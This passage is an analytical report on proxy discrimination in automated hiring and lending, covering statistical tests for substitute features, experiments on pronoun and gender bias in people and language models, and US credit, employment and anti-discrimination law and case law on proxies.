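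This method can test all the features together, so it catches combinations that predict group membership. It can't show whether the hiring model uses that information. Because it averages over everyone, it can also miss a rare value that strongly predicts membership. In a simulation from the November 2026 paper that introduced the third method below, only 1% of people had a certain value and about 92% of them belonged to the protected group, but the AUC was 0.51.

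**Watching a coefficient shift.** The auditor runs two regressions, one without gender and one with it:

outcome = m + c × feature + other legitimate factors

outcome = m′ + c′ × feature + k × gender + other legitimate factors

shift = c − c′

If the feature was standing in for gender, its coefficient should move towards zero once gender is added to the model. In the example, the career-break coefficient goes from −8 points to 0, and gender accounts for the full 20-point difference. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, flag a feature if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original coefficient, a threshold they chose themselves.

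They also found an error in how auditors usually calculate significance. The standard formula treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices, so it typically overstates the uncertainty. On car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies, with ZIP codes classified by whether most residents were non-white, the standard formula flagged no companies and the corrected one flagged 16.

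The test's result depends on which outcome the regression uses. The example uses the recruiters' past decisions, but an outside auditor often has only the model's output, which is what Huang and Hooker use. If the hiring model scores people only by career break, the career-break coefficient in a regression of its scores is −8 points with or without gender, so the test detects no shift. An unchanged coefficient also doesn't rule out unequal harm. If the recruiters had penalised career breaks themselves, equally for men and women, the coefficient would not change, but the penalty would still fall mostly on women.

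**Measuring proxy capacity.** Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, looks for the single most revealing value, or range of values, of a feature:

capacity = the largest value of P(woman | feature is in range R), over all ranges R

A feature counts as a substitute if its capacity reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the share of women among all applicants, and B is how many times as common the value must be among women as among men. Fixing B instead of T makes the test equally strict for small and large groups. With T fixed at 95%, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside a group as outside it for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common for a group that makes up 3%.

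Women make up 80% of people with a career break, so the capacity is 0.8. Sharma uses B = 19 in some examples and B = 3 in another. With equal numbers of men and women, these give thresholds of 0.95 and 0.75. The career break passes at 0.95, the stricter standard of proof, but fails at 0.75, and pronouns fail at both.

| Result in the invented example | Career break | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting gender | 0.65 | 0.96 |
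| Coefficient without gender | −8 points | −18.4 points |
| Coefficient with gender | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy capacity for women | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| How many times more common among women | 4 | 24 |

Proxy capacity can identify the specific value of a feature that reveals someone's protected attribute. On a standard census dataset, the test identified "husband" as a substitute for male and "wife" as a substitute for female. But it examines one feature at a time, so the career break, hobby and degree subject would each pass at B = 19, even though together they identify women with odds of 64 to 1. It also doesn't measure whether the feature affects anyone's result. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

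All three methods need the protected attribute, at least for a sample of people. An estimate can replace it, but its errors usually make a substitute look less closely related to the attribute than it is, much as they shrink a measured gap. The fairness team could use its pronoun file to check whether career breaks act as a substitute for gender, but not to check the pronoun field itself, because the file and the field would match perfectly.

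### When only the pronouns change

Detection methods look for patterns in existing data. An experiment that changes the pronouns and observes the result can show more directly whether a decision-maker reacts to them.

The largest field test is Eames's comparison of résumés with and without pronouns. Eames sent 3,985 pairs between May and October 2023 for jobs in 15 occupations and six American cities. The two résumés in a pair had the same level of education, years of relevant experience and sex implied by the name, but Eames varied other details at random so that they would appear to come from different people.

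The penalty of about 5.5 percentage points for they/them could be a reaction to non-binary applicants or to anyone who lists pronouns. Eames separated the two by comparing they/them with he/him and she/her, and still found a penalty of 3.6 to 3.8 points. On that estimate, non-binary identity accounts for about two-thirds of the effect. It could account for all of it, since the evidence of a penalty for he/him or she/her was weak. All three states in the study ban discrimination based on gender identity, so the penalty may be higher nationally.

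Language models seem to react differently. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 700 job descriptions. Each pair appeared twice, once with "he/him" or equivalent pronouns after the man's name and once with "she/her" or equivalent pronouns after the woman's. The models chose the candidate with pronouns 53% of the time, according to Kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*. The pronouns added little information about gender beyond the names, so most of this small preference was probably due to the presence of pronouns rather than the gender they indicated.

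Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used pronouns as the main signal of gender. They put she/her, he/him or they/them after 25 gender-neutral names and combined every version with 120 résumés. In a parallel test, they used male and female first names. Across the models, women were 14% more likely than men to get a "hire" answer, yet most models offered them less money. Candidates with they/them pronouns generally got the highest ratings for qualifications, but their hiring results showed no consistent pattern. The models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

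Later tests also found that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten of 13 models favoured women when screening résumés, by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points. One older model favoured men by 1.9 points, and two showed no gap. But in a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. An audit of interview selection alone could miss a bias in pay.

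Keita and colleagues changed the names, titles and pronouns in the résumé header together, so they can't isolate the effect of the pronouns. They tested the header separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic", using 300 of the résumés and four models, each in two recruiter roles. The male header raised the salary estimate in four of the eight combinations of model and role, while the stereotypically male words raised it in all eight. Those words would remain after an employer deleted every name and pronoun.

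### Gender that no record holds

A conventional hiring model uses columns of data that a developer can at least list. A language model takes the whole application as input and can infer gender from the text, even if the employer never collected that information.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much text this takes. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, without names, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to make 4,000 versions. They then asked language models to guess the candidate's gender. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and guessing at random here gives about 0.5. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

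| Information in the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| Job-related content only | 0.47 |
| + languages | 0.47 |
| + activities | 0.77 |
| + volunteering | 0.86 |
| + hobbies | 0.98 |

Human volunteers did almost as well with all four (0.96). The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as custom PC building on men's résumés and pastry baking on women's, so real résumés would probably reveal less about gender.

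When 18 models scored the résumés one at a time, the male versions ranked above the female versions in all four ethnic groups, but head-to-head comparisons gave mixed results. The higher male rankings don't prove that the models identified each candidate's gender and acted on it, because the researchers asked them to guess gender separately. A model might instead score a robotics club higher than a dance group, and the applicant's score would be the same either way.

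The models in Rozado's study, by contrast, chose men and women equally often once neutral labels replaced the names and alternated between the sexes. But those CVs were designed to contain no other clues to gender. Hiding names works when nothing else in the text reveals gender, which an employer can't assume about real applications.

An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, can leave the employer with a record of gender that no applicant supplied. For example, it might read about a women's rowing team, refer to the candidate as "she" in its working notes, and pass a summary to another agent. If the agent writes nothing down, the inference may still influence the score without leaving a readable trace. A ban on the gender column is a control on stored records. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that companies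 built their data controls around such records, each with an owner and a location.

Searching the agent's notes for "she" would catch some cases but miss others, because a model's stated reasons can leave out what drove its answer. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for reasons didn't reliably reduce bias. On average, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew slightly. Sharma suggests screening the text before the model reads it and rewriting any passage that reveals a protected group. Sharma hasn't tested this, and rewriting may change what the applicant meant.

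### Would removing every substitute ruin the model?

Nearly every useful feature correlates with some protected attribute. For example, years of experience correlate with age, and occupation correlates with sex. A developer who had to delete every such feature would have little left to predict with.

Deleting one feature may only slightly reduce a model's predictive performance. Sharma used Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and found that the lowest levels of education partly revealed membership of a small racial category. Removing education cut the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma then trained a second model to adjust the education values so that they revealed less about race. At the stronger settings, this kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution. Deleting dozens of features would reduce performance far more. In lending, if groups differ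 in how often they repay, any set of features that predicts repayment well will also carry information about the groups.

Correlation with gender alone is therefore a poor reason to delete a feature. The reason the feature helps the model matters more. In the invented data, career breaks predict hiring only because they track gender, so deleting them loses nothing worth keeping. If more experience predicted hiring equally well among men and women, its coefficient would remain after gender was added to the model, and the employer would have a better case for keeping it. Even then, the employer would have shown only that experience predicts recruiters' decisions, not that it predicts job performance. Pronouns are an easier case because they reveal gender almost perfectly and have little to do with job performance.

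A developer can also keep a feature and remove the part of its weight that comes from gender. In 2011, Pope and Sydnor, two economists whose coefficient test Huang and Hooker build on, proposed including the protected attribute during training and then giving everyone the same value for it when scoring. In the example, this would reduce the career-break penalty from 8 points to zero, but the developer would need the banned gender column. Using pronouns instead would reduce the penalty to about 1.4 points, provided that mismatched pronouns are no more common among people who took a break.

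## May a US company use pronouns to test for bias?

To check whether a model selects fewer women than men, a team needs some record of which applicants are women. How freely a US company can collect that information depends mostly on its industry. Employers may ask applicants their sex, but lenders usually may not, so the law on substitutes is most developed in credit.

### The ban on asking in credit

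The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars a lender arranging credit from asking about the sex, race, religion, color or national origin of the applicant or anyone else.

Mortgage lenders are the main exception. They have to ask because regulators use the answers to monitor their lending. For most other consumer loans, such as car loans and credit cards, the ban applies unless the lender is asking as part of a self-test. *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) created the self-test exception when the Federal Reserve Board ran Regulation B.

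A lender that uses the exception must tell applicants that they don't have to answer and that it wants the information to monitor its compliance with ECOA. It must also tell them that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on an applicant's answer or refusal to answer. If it plans to fill in missing answers from people's appearance or surnames, it must disclose that too.

A car lender can therefore ask applicants their sex directly, rather than relying on pronouns, as long as it asks as part of a study that qualifies as a self-test.

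### What the self-test privilege covers

The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* defines a self-test as one that a lender designs and uses specifically to find out whether it complies with ECOA or Regulation B. The test must also produce information that the lender couldn't get from its loan files, application files or other transaction records. A typical self-test sends fictitious applicants to a branch to see whether staff treat them differently.

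In return, the results are privileged, so neither a government agency nor an applicant can obtain them or use them to prove that the lender violated ECOA. The privilege does not cover most statistical testing.

| Test by a lender | Does the privilege apply? |
|---|---|
| Fictitious applicants, alike except for sex | Yes |
| Survey that collects new information from applicants | Yes, for the new information |
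| Approval rates by sex, from data that mortgage lenders must collect | No |
| Approval rates by a title or pronoun already in the application file | No |
| Approval rates by race, estimated from names and addresses in the files | Probably not |

The last two rows apply the general rule that a statistical analysis of existing loan files is not privileged. According to BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, such an analysis is discoverable, meaning the other side in a lawsuit can demand it and use it against the bank.

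The privilege is limited even for a qualifying test. If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must correct the problem, for example by offering credit to people it wrongly rejected. The lender loses the privilege if it publishes any of the results or cites them in its defence, though it can share them with an outside consultant. The privilege doesn't apply in a lawsuit brought only under state law.

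Until July 2026, Regulation B treated an unjustified gap in outcomes as a possible violation of ECOA, so a lender that measured gaps was clearly testing its compliance with ECOA. The CFPB has now removed that theory of liability from the regulation. A test of compliance with other laws doesn't count as a self-test, so a lender that measures gaps only because of state law may have lost both the privilege and permission to ask the question. A lender checking whether its staff or software treat similar men and women differently has a better claim to both. This is an inference from the regulation's wording, and a court might read the exception more generously.

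### Is a pronoun a title?

Regulation B has a separate rule for titles. An application form may ask for one, "such as Ms., Miss, Mr., or Mrs.", if it says that the choice is optional. The rest of the form must use only terms that are "neutral as to sex".

No regulator or court is known to have decided whether an optional pronoun field fits this rule. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.5*, covers neither titles nor pronouns.

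A lender could argue that "such as" means the list is not exhaustive. Titles and pronouns both tell staff how to address a customer, and "Mr." reveals a person's sex about as clearly as "he/him" does, so banning pronouns while allowing titles would prevent no obvious harm.

On the other hand, a pronoun isn't a title in ordinary English, and courts may be reluctant to read an exception to a ban broadly. A menu that offers "she/her" and "he/him" also isn't neutral as to sex. An empty box labelled "Pronouns" would be neutral, but the lender would still be asking a question that most people answer by revealing their sex. The commentary lets lenders ask questions that indirectly reveal marital status, such as whether an applicant owes alimony, but that passage concerns credit-related information, and pronouns have nothing to do with whether someone will repay a loan.

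The case against the pronoun field seems somewhat stronger. A lender that wrongly concludes it may include the field would break the rule on asking and might also give an applicant evidence of discrimination. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB wrote that asking about marital status, age or income for a purpose ECOA doesn't allow is direct evidence that the lender may have considered a prohibited characteristic. The agency could easily reason the same way about sex.

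A lender has little need to take this risk. It can offer the optional title field and count applicants who choose "Mr." as men and those who choose "Ms.", "Miss" or "Mrs." as women. It should merge the women's titles before the analysis, because "Miss" and "Mrs." also reveal marital status, another protected attribute in credit. Alternatively, it can estimate sex from the first names it already holds, which the ban on asking doesn't cover.

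### Employers may ask

In employment law, by contrast, the Uniform Guidelines call for employers to keep selection records by sex and race. The EEOC's guidelines on sex discrimination have also long allowed employers to ask on application forms whether someone is male or female, or "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Miss", if they ask in good faith and for a nondiscriminatory purpose. The EEOC has voted to end large companies' yearly reports on their workers' sex and race, but employers can still ask. Some states restrict application questions further, so a national employer has to check each state's rules.

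An employer therefore doesn't need pronouns as a way around a federal ban, because there is no ban to get around.

New York City goes further and effectively requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have actual demographic data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) is the city's official guidance on the yearly bias audits under Local Law 144. It bars auditors from using imputed or inferred demographic data, so an employer that never asked applicants for their sex can't have software guess it from their names for the audit. If there is too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use records from other employers that use the same tool, or test data.

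The guidance doesn't cover pronouns. Applicants supply their own pronouns, whereas software would have to guess. But an applicant who enters "she/her" hasn't stated her sex, and an auditor who records her as "female" is inferring it, even if the inference is usually correct. The safer reading is that an official audit can't use pronouns to fill in the sex category.

In the invented hiring case, pronouns aren't needed because the form has a gender field. If the lawyers' memo also kept that field from the auditor, the employer would be hiding the correct data from the person the city requires to look at it. The employer couldn't easily use test data instead, because the city allows that only when real data are insufficient. The fairness team can't do the audit itself, because people who helped develop the tool don't count as independent.

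The city's rule covers only the official audit, so it doesn't stop the team from comparing pronoun groups for its own purposes. Employers may face stricter enforcement after a critical review by the state comptroller, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so they may have more reason than before to get the official audit right.

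### Insurers and estimated race

Insurance regulators in two states have viewed inference differently. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. In 2023, the state's insurance division drafted a testing rule for life insurers, which seldom know their customers' race. The draft required them to estimate race with BIFSG, the variant of BISG that adds first names.

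In a July 2024 circular letter, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers to test their underwriting and pricing for bias against protected groups whose membership they know or can reasonably infer. The inference must use accepted statistical methods, but the department did not prescribe a particular one. An insurer in Manhattan could therefore estimate race to test its prices, but it could not use those estimates to complete the city's audit of its hiring software.

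### How regulators came to accept BISG

Federal lending regulators had been estimating race for years by then because the ban on asking left them short of data too. They had to check car lenders for racial discrimination, but the lenders generally weren't allowed to record anyone's race, as the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains.

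The Federal Reserve identified Hispanic car buyers from a Census Bureau list of Spanish surnames. The federal banking regulators' joint examination procedures also let examiners use "a surrogate for a prohibited basis group characteristic" when comparing loan files, such as surnames for ethnicity or first names for sex. The CFPB adopted these procedures, then estimated sex from the Social Security Administration's records of baby names and used BISG to estimate race. In 2013, the lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million over its car loans in a case that relied on such estimates.

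The CFPB published its code but did not require lenders to use the same method, and it treated statistics as only one factor in a review. Regulators still expected lenders to check their own lending with proxy data, according to JD Supra.

Lenders disputed BISG's accuracy more than the principle of estimating race. A study commissioned by their trade group, the American Financial Services Association, found significant bias and high error rates, according to *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2014). *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) used mortgage data that include reported race to compare BISG with simpler methods based on surname, location or both, and found that BISG predicted reported race best. Both findings can be true because the best available method can still misclassify many people, as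 BIFSG did with the North Carolina voters.

The legal acceptance of BISG therefore amounts to a long-standing practice among agencies of using it only for testing. None of these agencies suggested that a lender could use estimated race to approve or price a loan. Pronouns have no comparable record with regulators, although first names do.

### The end of the effects test

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate impact, or the "effects test", from Regulation B. Since the rule took effect on 21 July, the regulation has stated that ECOA does not provide for that test. Lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, including when they intentionally use neutral criteria as proxies.

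The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal age discrimination law and the Fair Housing Act. All three contain phrases about the consequences of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status. ECOA has no such phrase and bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics. The Federal Reserve had based the effects test on reports by congressional committees, which the CFPB considered too weak to outweigh the text.

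The agency received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Some pointed out that Congress passed ECOA soon after the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A Senate report on the 1976 amendments also stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

Opponents had a stronger example in the Fair Housing Act. Its section on property loans and similar transactions has no wording about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replied that the same section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without such claims, and that ECOA has no equivalent. The distinction is reasonable, but by relying on it the CFPB concedes that a statute can cover disparate impact without a phrase about consequences.

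Some lenders supported the rule but asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxy analysis to estimate the demographic make-up of their applicant pool and check their compliance. Other laws would still expose them to disparate-impact claims, so they would need to know where disparities existed.

The CFPB declined to make the change. It said that the necessary guidance on ECOA compliance would probably be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation, and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on the other laws. The rule therefore neither endorses nor forbids proxy testing.

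Lawyers may worry more about another passage, in which the CFPB objected that disparate-impact liability compels lenders to analyse their policies by protected group and potentially change the outcomes, as though the first led naturally to the second. But its constitutional objection was to treating similar people differently to balance the results, which a lender that only measures its results hasn't done.

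The CFPB also still uses statistics in its own examinations. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), its July manual for examiners, tells them to use statistical analyses "whenever appropriate" when they choose what to examine. The manual drops the joint procedures' sections on disparate impact but keeps the comparison of loan files, where those procedures allowed surrogates. It also still lists self-tests as a permitted reason to ask for an applicant's sex or race. The CFPB would therefore struggle to argue that a lender breaks the law simply by running a similar analysis.

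A court may strike down the rule. On 27 May, two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued to overturn it (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The companies help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026), so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

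The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so lenders have to follow it for now. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the loser will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

### What remains of disparate impact

The credit rule is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible". That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The Departments of Transportation, Education and Health and the Federal Trade Commission have also pulled back from it, and the EEOC has proposed withdrawing its own guidance.

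Agencies can change their own rules and enforcement priorities, but they can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a rejected applicant can sue on that basis even if the EEOC declines to pursue the complaint. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act also stands, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims, while credit card companies no longer face them under Regulation B.

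State law may matter most in the next few years. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, jointly published the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office). They affirmed that their civil rights laws cover unjustified disparate impacts as well as intentional discrimination. They also made organisations responsible for ensuring their policies are fair, and said that collecting data can help.

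The guidance creates no new obligations and doesn't discuss pronouns or estimated race. But an employer that recruits nationally is likely to have applicants in several of these states, and it would take a considerable risk if it stopped measuring gaps because federal agencies had lost interest in them.

### Does a test create evidence against the company?

The memo in the hiring case rests on a real concern. If the fairness team reports an impact ratio of 0.75 and a rejected applicant sues, her lawyers will ask for the report. Federal employment law has no equivalent of credit law's self-test privilege. If the company's lawyers commission the test in order to give legal advice, attorney-client privilege may protect the report and discussions about it, but it won't protect the underlying applications and selections.

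Those records weaken the memo's strategy because the applicant's lawyers can request them and have a statistician calculate the same ratio in an afternoon. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, so it is no defence that the company never measured the gap. Under the Uniform Guidelines, missing records can even count against the company.

Waiting also lets the gap affect more people. If the model had selected she/her applicants at the he/him rate of 30%, 210 more of them would have got interviews. If the employer hires on this scale four times a year and nobody checks for the gap for two years, the shortfall grows to 1,680 interviews. The company could have prevented most of that shortfall by testing after the first round.

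A report can prove when the company knew about a gap, which a plaintiff can't reconstruct from the records. If managers read the report and renew the model unchanged, it will look terrible in court. In a case of intentional discrimination, it could support a claim for punitive damages, which require malice or reckless indifference to the applicant's rights. Lawyers are right to worry about this risk, but it is a reason to decide before the test who will investigate a bad result and who can suspend the model. It would justify avoiding the test only if the company had already decided to do nothing about a gap.

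Using pronouns in place of gender doesn't reduce any of this exposure. A court would understand a comparison of "she/her" with "he/him" as a comparison of women with men, and could just as readily order the company to produce it. An email explaining that the team switched to pronouns because the lawyers banned gender would not help the company's case either.

### The verdict for the hiring case

The fairness team may use the pronoun field to test the model for bias. Federal employment law doesn't forbid this, and the test doesn't change any applicant's result. The pronouns should stay in their separate file, away from recruiters and the model's inputs. Because applicants gave their pronouns so that emails would address them correctly, the company should also check that its privacy notice covers bias testing, particularly in California, where state privacy law protects job applicants.

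The same law allows the team to run this test with the gender field, which more directly measures what the team wants to know and which New York's auditor will need anyway. The lawyers should replace their ban on the gender column with a ban on using either column to score or select anyone. The team could then keep the pronoun data to check the gender data, or to test separately whether people who enter they/them fare worse.

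## When does US law treat a substitute as the protected attribute?

Suppose the company ignores this advice and a developer adds the pronoun field to the hiring model's inputs. The model learns to give she/her applicants lower scores, and a woman who didn't get an interview sues for disparate treatment. Title VII bans discrimination because of sex but doesn't mention pronouns, so the company replies that its model was never given her sex.

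For over a century, courts have heard versions of the defense that a rule doesn't mention race. Oklahoma once required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted the descendants of anyone entitled to vote on 1 January 1866. The exemption didn't mention race, but only eight northern states let African Americans vote in that year, as noted in *Davis v. Guam* (2019) by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states and the Pacific territories. The Supreme Court struck down the Oklahoma rule in 1915.

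Courts have upheld other substitutes, including some that matched the protected group almost perfectly. Judges consider how closely the substitute tracks the group, but also why someone chose it and whether it serves a purpose unrelated to the group.

### How close is close enough?

Justice Antonin Scalia gave the most quoted example in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), writing that a "tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". Almost everyone who wears a yarmulke is Jewish, and it is hard to think of a reason to tax yarmulkes except to burden Jews. Scalia's reasoning needed both facts. The clinics that sued argued that the protesters blocking them were targeting women. Almost everyone who seeks an abortion is a woman, but the Court replied that people can oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to hostility to women.

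Gray hair, as a substitute for age, is the standard example in the appeals courts. It comes from Judge Cudahy (1992), in *McWright v. Alexander*. Debra McWright, a US Department of Education employee who could not bear children after having polio, asked for leave to care for an adopted baby. Her managers wanted the dates in advance, but adoptive parents seldom know when a child will arrive. The trial judge dismissed her disability discrimination claim because the requirement would also have burdened a fertile woman who chose to adopt.

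The appeals court revived the claim. Cudahy warned that employers can't use a "technically neutral classification" to get around the ban on intentional discrimination. A few young people have gray hair, but the "fit" between gray hair and age is so close that rejecting gray-haired applicants amounts to rejecting older ones, which Cudahy called "constructive" disparate treatment. The ruling only let McWright try to prove her case, and Cudahy described the court's suggestions about the department's motives as speculation.

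In *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), the Ninth Circuit defined proxy discrimination as the use of seemingly neutral criteria "so closely associated with the disfavored group" that using them amounts to naming the group. This helps plaintiffs considerably, because if the association is close enough, a court can infer discrimination from the rule itself, without direct evidence of intent such as an admission or a hostile email.

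In *Davis v. Guam*, the substitute matched the protected attribute closely enough to be treated as that attribute. In 2000, Guam's legislature planned a vote on the island's relationship with the United States and limited it to "Native Inhabitants of Guam". The law defined them as people who had become US citizens through a 1950 statute, together with their descendants. Guam turned away Arnold Davis, a resident who didn't meet the definition, and he sued.

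Guam argued that its definition was political because it depended on a citizenship law. But earlier Guam laws had used nearly the same definition for "Chamorro", the island's indigenous people, and census figures suggested that 98.6% of those who gained citizenship in 1950 were Chamorro. The court held that the definition was a substitute for race, and added that a substitute need not match the protected group exactly.

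The judges did not treat every rule about ancestry as a rule about race. Inheritance law, for example, favours a person's descendants, and nobody considers that racial discrimination. In a footnote, the judges limited their decision to ancestry and race under the Fifteenth Amendment, which covers voting. But they took their definition of proxy discrimination from cases on ordinary discrimination statutes, and other Ninth Circuit judges soon applied the *Davis* test to such a statute.

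In *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington* (2020), Kaiser's health insurance covered cochlear implants but no other treatment for hearing loss. Two customers with disabling hearing loss, who needed other treatment, argued that Kaiser was using hearing loss as a substitute for disability. They had no other evidence that Kaiser meant to discriminate, so Judge Nguyen called the closeness of the fit between hearing loss and disability "the crucial question".

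The customers didn't answer that question in their complaint. The exclusion was overinclusive because it also affected people with hearing loss who aren't disabled. It was also underinclusive because covered implants might meet the needs of many people who are disabled. The customers didn't say how many people were in either group. The court upheld the dismissal but let them try again, for instance by showing that the exclusion mostly affected disabled people.

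A plaintiff suing over pronouns would have an easier case than one suing over career breaks. In the invented training data, 96% of the people in the she/her group are women, and 96% of all women are in that group. Career breaks correspond much less closely to sex, because most women didn't take one.

### When a close correlation isn't enough

If a high percentage settled the matter, the Supreme Court would have decided several of its best-known cases differently.

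In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a California disability insurance programme that didn't cover normal pregnancy. The exclusion affected only women, but the Court reasoned that the programme divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, a group that included both sexes. The Court later extended this reasoning to Title VII. Congress overrode it for employment in 1978 by defining sex discrimination to include pregnancy discrimination.

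In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), Helen Feeney challenged a law that gave veterans priority for state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the legislators must have known that few women would benefit. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway. To prove intentional discrimination, Feeney had to show that the legislature passed the law at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

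*Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) applied similar reasoning to a company that fired Walter Biggins, 62, a few weeks before he would have reached the ten years of service needed to secure his pension. The Court held that an employer can consider years of service without considering age, even though the two correlate, because a 35-year-old may have more than ten years with a company and an older worker may be new. Firing someone to avoid paying a pension is illegal under a different statute, but it isn't necessarily age discrimination.

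| Substitute | Protected attribute | Fit | Did the court treat it as the attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from Guam's citizens of 1950 | Race | About 98.6% Chamorro | Yes |
| Being a veteran in Massachusetts | Sex | Over 98% men | No |
| Pregnancy, in California's insurance | Sex | 100% women | No, but Congress changed employment law |
| Years of service | Age | Correlated, no figure | No, unless the employer uses it to target older workers |
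| Hearing loss | Disability | Unknown | No, for lack of evidence |

Guam's definition and the veterans' preference each covered people who nearly all belonged to one group, and the percentages were almost the same, but the courts reached opposite results. This is partly because the percentage shows how many of the people covered belong to the group, not how many of the group are covered. Nearly all veterans were men, but many men weren't veterans, and they lost out alongside women. The preference also had an intelligible purpose, which was to reward military service. Guam's definition, by contrast, covered nearly all Chamorros and closely copied a definition that had named them.

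In *Hazen Paper*, the Court said that pension status could still be a proxy for age if an employer targets workers who are close to getting a pension because it assumes they are old. The same criterion can therefore be lawful at one company and discriminatory at another, depending on why the managers used it.

A court may not treat a substitute as the protected attribute even when the two match almost perfectly. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, discusses a 2022 case about a health plan that paid little for outpatient dialysis. The majority held that the plan treated everyone alike because the same dialysis terms applied to every member. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan quoted the yarmulke line and argued that limiting payments for dialysis was really limiting payments for people with kidney failure. The case concerned a Medicare statute rather than civil rights law, but a company defending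 a substitute would cite it.

### Proving why someone chose the substitute

Evidence of intent can make up for a looser fit between the substitute and the protected attribute. In *Pac. Shores Properties*, residents of Newport Beach, California, wanted to get rid of group homes for people recovering from addiction, whom federal law protects as disabled. The city passed a zoning ordinance that didn't mention disability. It required some shared homes to get a permit and banned others, such as fraternities and boarding houses, from residential areas.

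The trial judge thought the homes had to identify similar businesses that the city had treated better. The appeals court disagreed, because that rule would protect anyone willing to harm some outsiders along with the intended targets. The court called this practice "overdiscrimination" and considered it just as illegal. Proxy discrimination uses a criterion that almost exclusively indicates a protected group. The court said overdiscrimination differs from it in degree, because the criterion catches more outsiders.

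To decide whether the homes had enough evidence of intent, the court used a list of factors from the Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights* decision of 1977:

- statistics that are hard to explain except by discrimination
- the history behind the decision
- the sequence of events that led to it
- departures from normal procedure
- what the decision-makers said at the time

The homes had evidence on all of them. The ordinance was set to cut the number of beds in group homes by 40%. The city had drafted it through a private committee, which it had never done before. A council member had said publicly that the drafters would have liked to ban group homes outright, but that only neutral wording had any hope of surviving a lawsuit. The appeals court sent the case back for trial because a jury could find that the city had chosen the wording to hide its purpose. The court didn't decide whether the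 city had discriminated.

The career-break penalty in the invented hiring model shows why intent matters. If a manager asks for the penalty because it will keep women out, the company has done what the Court warned about in *Hazen Paper*. If the penalty comes from a training run that nobody examined, an applicant would probably have to rely on disparate impact instead. A developer who notices the penalty but keeps it to meet a deadline is harder to classify. Under *Feeney*, knowing that the penalty will harm women isn't the same as intending that harm. But a jury can infer purpose from conduct, and may not believe the deadline was the real reason, particularly if removing the penalty would have taken an hour.

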